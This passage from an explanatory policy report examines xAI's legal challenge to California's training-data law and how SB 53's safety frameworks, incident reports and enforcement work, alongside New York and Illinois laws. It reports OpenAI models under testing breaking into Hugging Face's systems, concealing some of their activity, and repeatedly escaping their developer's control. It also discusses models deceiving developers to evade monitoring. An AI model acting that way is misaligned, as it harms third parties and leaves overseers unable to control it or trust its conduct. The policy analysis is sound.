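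The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI told the court that facts about datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues both that California is seizing this property outright and that the law defeats the reasonable expectations on which xAI invested. Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 could help xAI, because a developer could not have known about the duty when it built those earlier models. But xAI must also show that a high-level summary would reveal a secret, and this is the weak part of its claim. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty, and California maintains that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to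 give up. xAI answers that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. A list that named an unusual source could do that, but an entry such as "public internet data" seems unlikely to.

xAI argues that the Act is vague because it leaves "dataset" and "data point" undefined. The complaint's best example, reported in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, is whether a developer may name "the Internet" as a source or must list items such as the Library of Congress. The four summaries lend this objection some support.

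The free-speech claim matters most beyond this case. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, but courts give businesses less protection when the speech concerns what they sell. A judge therefore has to choose among three levels of review:

| Level of review | What California must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
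| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | A rule that directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Jesus Bernal, in the trial court |
| Relaxed review, from *Zauderer* (1985) | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

The choice of test could well decide the case. Under relaxed review, California would only have to show a reasonable link between the summaries and consumers' choices. Under strict scrutiny, xAI could point to any workable alternative that compels less speech, such as a confidential report to a regulator, and the state would have to explain why that would not be enough.

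xAI argues for strict scrutiny partly because legislators discussed bias in training data, which the company treats as a political subject. It also wants to confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. In a brief to the Supreme Court in a separate case, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach "has no limiting principle". The law here is unsettled. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services, and LawAI, a research institute, counts that ruling among several developments that have made disclosure laws harder to defend.

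### The March ruling

Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces passages in which the judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use or trust. For example, someone might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data before relying on its medical answers. Bernal saw nothing in the Act aimed at influencing what models say, and noted that the language xAI quoted about biased data came from the Labor Federation, not legislators.

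On vagueness, Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone" but thought the list of topics made it clear enough. xAI had also used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. More generally, the judge criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

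Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial but declined to use the relaxed test, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. Bernal wrote that under intermediate scrutiny, xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", though not a likelihood. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law goes further than it needs to. Consumer curiosity alone would generally not justify the law.

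### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Bonta replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief, which also supports relaxed review and argues that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems.

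Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by a coalition of 28 scholars and groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. In its brief, the group notes that xAI's own lawyer likened training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets in February. It also argues convincingly that bias is often a technical fault unrelated to politics. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will make poor predictions for Sundays.

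*X Corp. v. Bonta* is a harder precedent for California. In that case, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2024 against a state law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain contested kinds of content. The brief distinguishes the case by arguing that the companies had to reveal opinions, whereas AB 2013 requires only facts about a product. That seems right for sources and dates. It is a little less obvious for topics that require a developer to explain its purposes, though explaining why duplicates were removed from a dataset does not seem to reveal a political opinion.

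The coalition overstates the benefits, however, when it argues that disclosure would help the public judge whether developers trained on datasets known to contain images of child abuse. Readers could do that only if developers named their datasets, and a description such as "publicly available data" doesn't identify any. xAI argues in its complaint, excerpted in the National Law Review, that consumers are "far more interested" in how a product performs than in its training data. That is surely true of most people who use a chatbot, but a hospital or bank choosing a model has legal reasons to care about both.

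The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report relayed by Popular AI. The question is difficult for California because the twelve topics are expressly not a complete list and almost any fact about a product could interest some buyer. The state's best answer is probably that *Zauderer* does not cover controversial or unduly burdensome disclosures.

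The appeals court had published no decision by November 28, and developers must still publish their summaries. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would mostly affect AB 2013, but a broad free-speech ruling could also endanger SB 53 and similar laws in other states, as legal experts warned in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. If the court upholds the March ruling under the intermediate test, xAI can return to the lower court and try to prove that the summaries do little to help consumers. It could cite Shen and colleagues as evidence, although they want stronger disclosure rules.

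## California's SB 53: public safety documents from the largest developers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on the same day as AB 2013 but deals with catastrophic risks rather than training data. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing those risks and follow it. If a developer breaks its plan, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law's first year brought an alleged breach, a serious incident that the state decided was not reportable, and evidence that developers often weaken their plans without clearly telling readers.

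### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. The bill places more duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

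The Act's fines also apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. The definition does not cover harms such as biased hiring decisions or copied drawings.

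### The four documents

| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; a changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
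| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. It must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which can include NIST's voluntary framework. But the Act only requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic and sets no minimum standards.

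The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, as most of them did before the law existed. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose training data in this report or in any of the other three documents.

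The summaries of internal use could be the most informative of the four because they cover models that the public can't yet try. However, a developer only has to summarise the assessments it carries out. Arnold and Llerena of LawAI point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that such a reporting duty can encourage companies to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum for the assessments.

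Incident reports can contain just as little detail. The Act requires each report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must send legislators and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents.

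Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The Act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for warning the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. General labour law still protects other employees who report a violation, but SB 53 leaves so much to the developer that something dangerous may not be a violation.

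### Promises the state can enforce

SB 53, like NIST's guidance, lets developers choose their own commitments, but it makes those commitments binding. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If it then releases a model they haven't tested, the attorney general can sue over the broken promise, and can sue again if the developer falsely claims in its transparency report that the biologists took part. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt.

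The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework could still be liable for breaking it.

The maximum penalty is modest, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A developer can also reduce its risk of a penalty by writing its framework in general terms, or by replacing a firm promise with a weaker one and publishing a justification within 30 days.

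### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the framework requires to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work.

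OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" but said it required the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had stated this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It judged from proxy tests and its own experts' opinion that the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

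The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official outcome was public by early December 2026. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's published promise with its published safety report and identify the sentence they thought it had broken, which nobody could do with the training-data summaries under AB 2013. But OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it, ran the tests and judged the results. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers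 would have a reason to write clearly, but without such a ruling they benefit from ambiguity.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced a breach.

State officials concluded that SB 53 had not required a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law was not meant to require reports of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

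The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is injured or killed
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass
- a developer loses control of a model and a person is injured or killed

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

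In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the models had deceived OpenAI, and that a test of hacking skill was not a test designed to provoke deception. It was harder to argue that the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, because it did limited damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury. A later outside investigation, published after the hearing, reported that the models had concealed some of their activity. This strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

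The state's reading is defensible, but it exposes a flaw in the definition. A developer must decide whether an incident shows increased risk before it has to report it, although reporting is meant to help the state make that judgement. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, worried more broadly that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

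The outside investigation was also limited. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it said it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the proposal would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, especially attempts to get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It would also require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

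Darren Kimura of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, suspected a commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. That would be a serious drawback if the rules reached start-ups, but California could confine them to developers above the $500 million threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

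In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

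Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, which resembles conduct that SB 53 covers. But SB 53 offers only a capped penalty for such conduct, and Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That may be why he sued under older laws. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

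In the complaint, Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no SB 53 document had made public. Even if the Act had required a report on every case, those reports would have been confidential. Bonta says OpenAI otherwise answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so the attorney general has had trouble getting records even with the legal power to demand them.

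Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to strengthen AI safeguards and set "speed limits" on development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

### How developers revise their promises

A binding framework is less useful if the developer can weaken it without telling anyone. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. The study compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which together contained 710 commitments, and recorded whether each commitment was unchanged, stronger, weaker, moved to another document, removed or new.

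Zhu then checked whether the developer's published account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, was enough to tell a reader that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions, but the other eight of the twelve pairs had one. In those eight pairs, the accounts fell short for 64% of the material changes. This figure includes changes that the developer mentioned only vaguely, for example by saying that it had made some safeguards "less prescriptive". The accounts did not mention 30% of the changes at all.

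Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. On the strict count, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. In one case, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, leaving only a reference to "historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

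The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If those count as changes, just under half of all changes weakened the frameworks. New commitments don't cancel out lost ones, but they show that developers were also adding to the frameworks.

The study also relies heavily on AI coders. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the independent re-coding, and the sample includes Anthropic's own frameworks. Zhu was the only human who coded the data. Zhu's main results held up when other Claude models coded a sample, but those models' agreement with the final codes on whether a developer had announced a change fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. The broad pattern seems believable, though the exact percentages are less certain, and Zhu published the texts and codes so that others can check the results.

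SB 53 does little about this problem because the justification it requires explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed. Three of the pairs with accounts predate the law and five come after it, and the strict rate was 60% in the first group and 67% in the second. Eight pairs are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction.

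A marked-up copy would serve much the same purpose, and Anthropic has published one for five of the seven revisions to its framework, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Readers who have the old text can make their own comparison. However, Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so nobody can now check that framework's changelog against them.

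### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) describes the amended SB 53 as building on the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

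Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, and public bodies check their claims. That evidence then informs the next law. Some of the people involved have since joined organisations with a direct interest in SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, is at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services.

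The argument for gathering evidence is good, but SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also noted that a developer could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The California Report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, so the law omits an important part of the advice behind it. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and better information on serious incidents.

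*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues the opposite. It says that experts have not agreed on how to define or measure dangerous behaviour in AI, so detailed technical rules could lock poor methods into law and discourage experiments. It argues that disclosure costs less and gives legislators facts to work with. The foundation does worry that quarterly summaries will become a formality, and that a fixed computing threshold will miss capable models as training becomes more efficient.

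The foundation's case for starting small is sensible, but it depends on the law producing useful information. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident, and the public learned what happened from the companies and later from the lawsuit. A wider duty to report incidents would fit the foundation's argument, since it would add facts without regulating how developers build their models.

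### New York, Illinois and outside assessors

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with SB 53 as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the "right starting point". New York will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the shorter deadline would not have helped in the Hugging Face case.

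Illinois goes further on verification by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could investigate the kind of dispute that arose over GPT-5.3-Codex without waiting for a watchdog to notice it. Audits would do less to address weak promises. Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current framework will accept every unannounced change as the new baseline, so auditors would also need the earlier versions.

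Two companies have already given outside assessors access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

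These assessors can see far more than readers of a transparency report can, and Anthropic's terms look much better than the ones OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation. But the companies chose the assessors and agreed on the terms with them, and SB 53 does not require other developers to do the same. The Illinois audits will be the first that a state requires, unless Congress preempts them before 2028.
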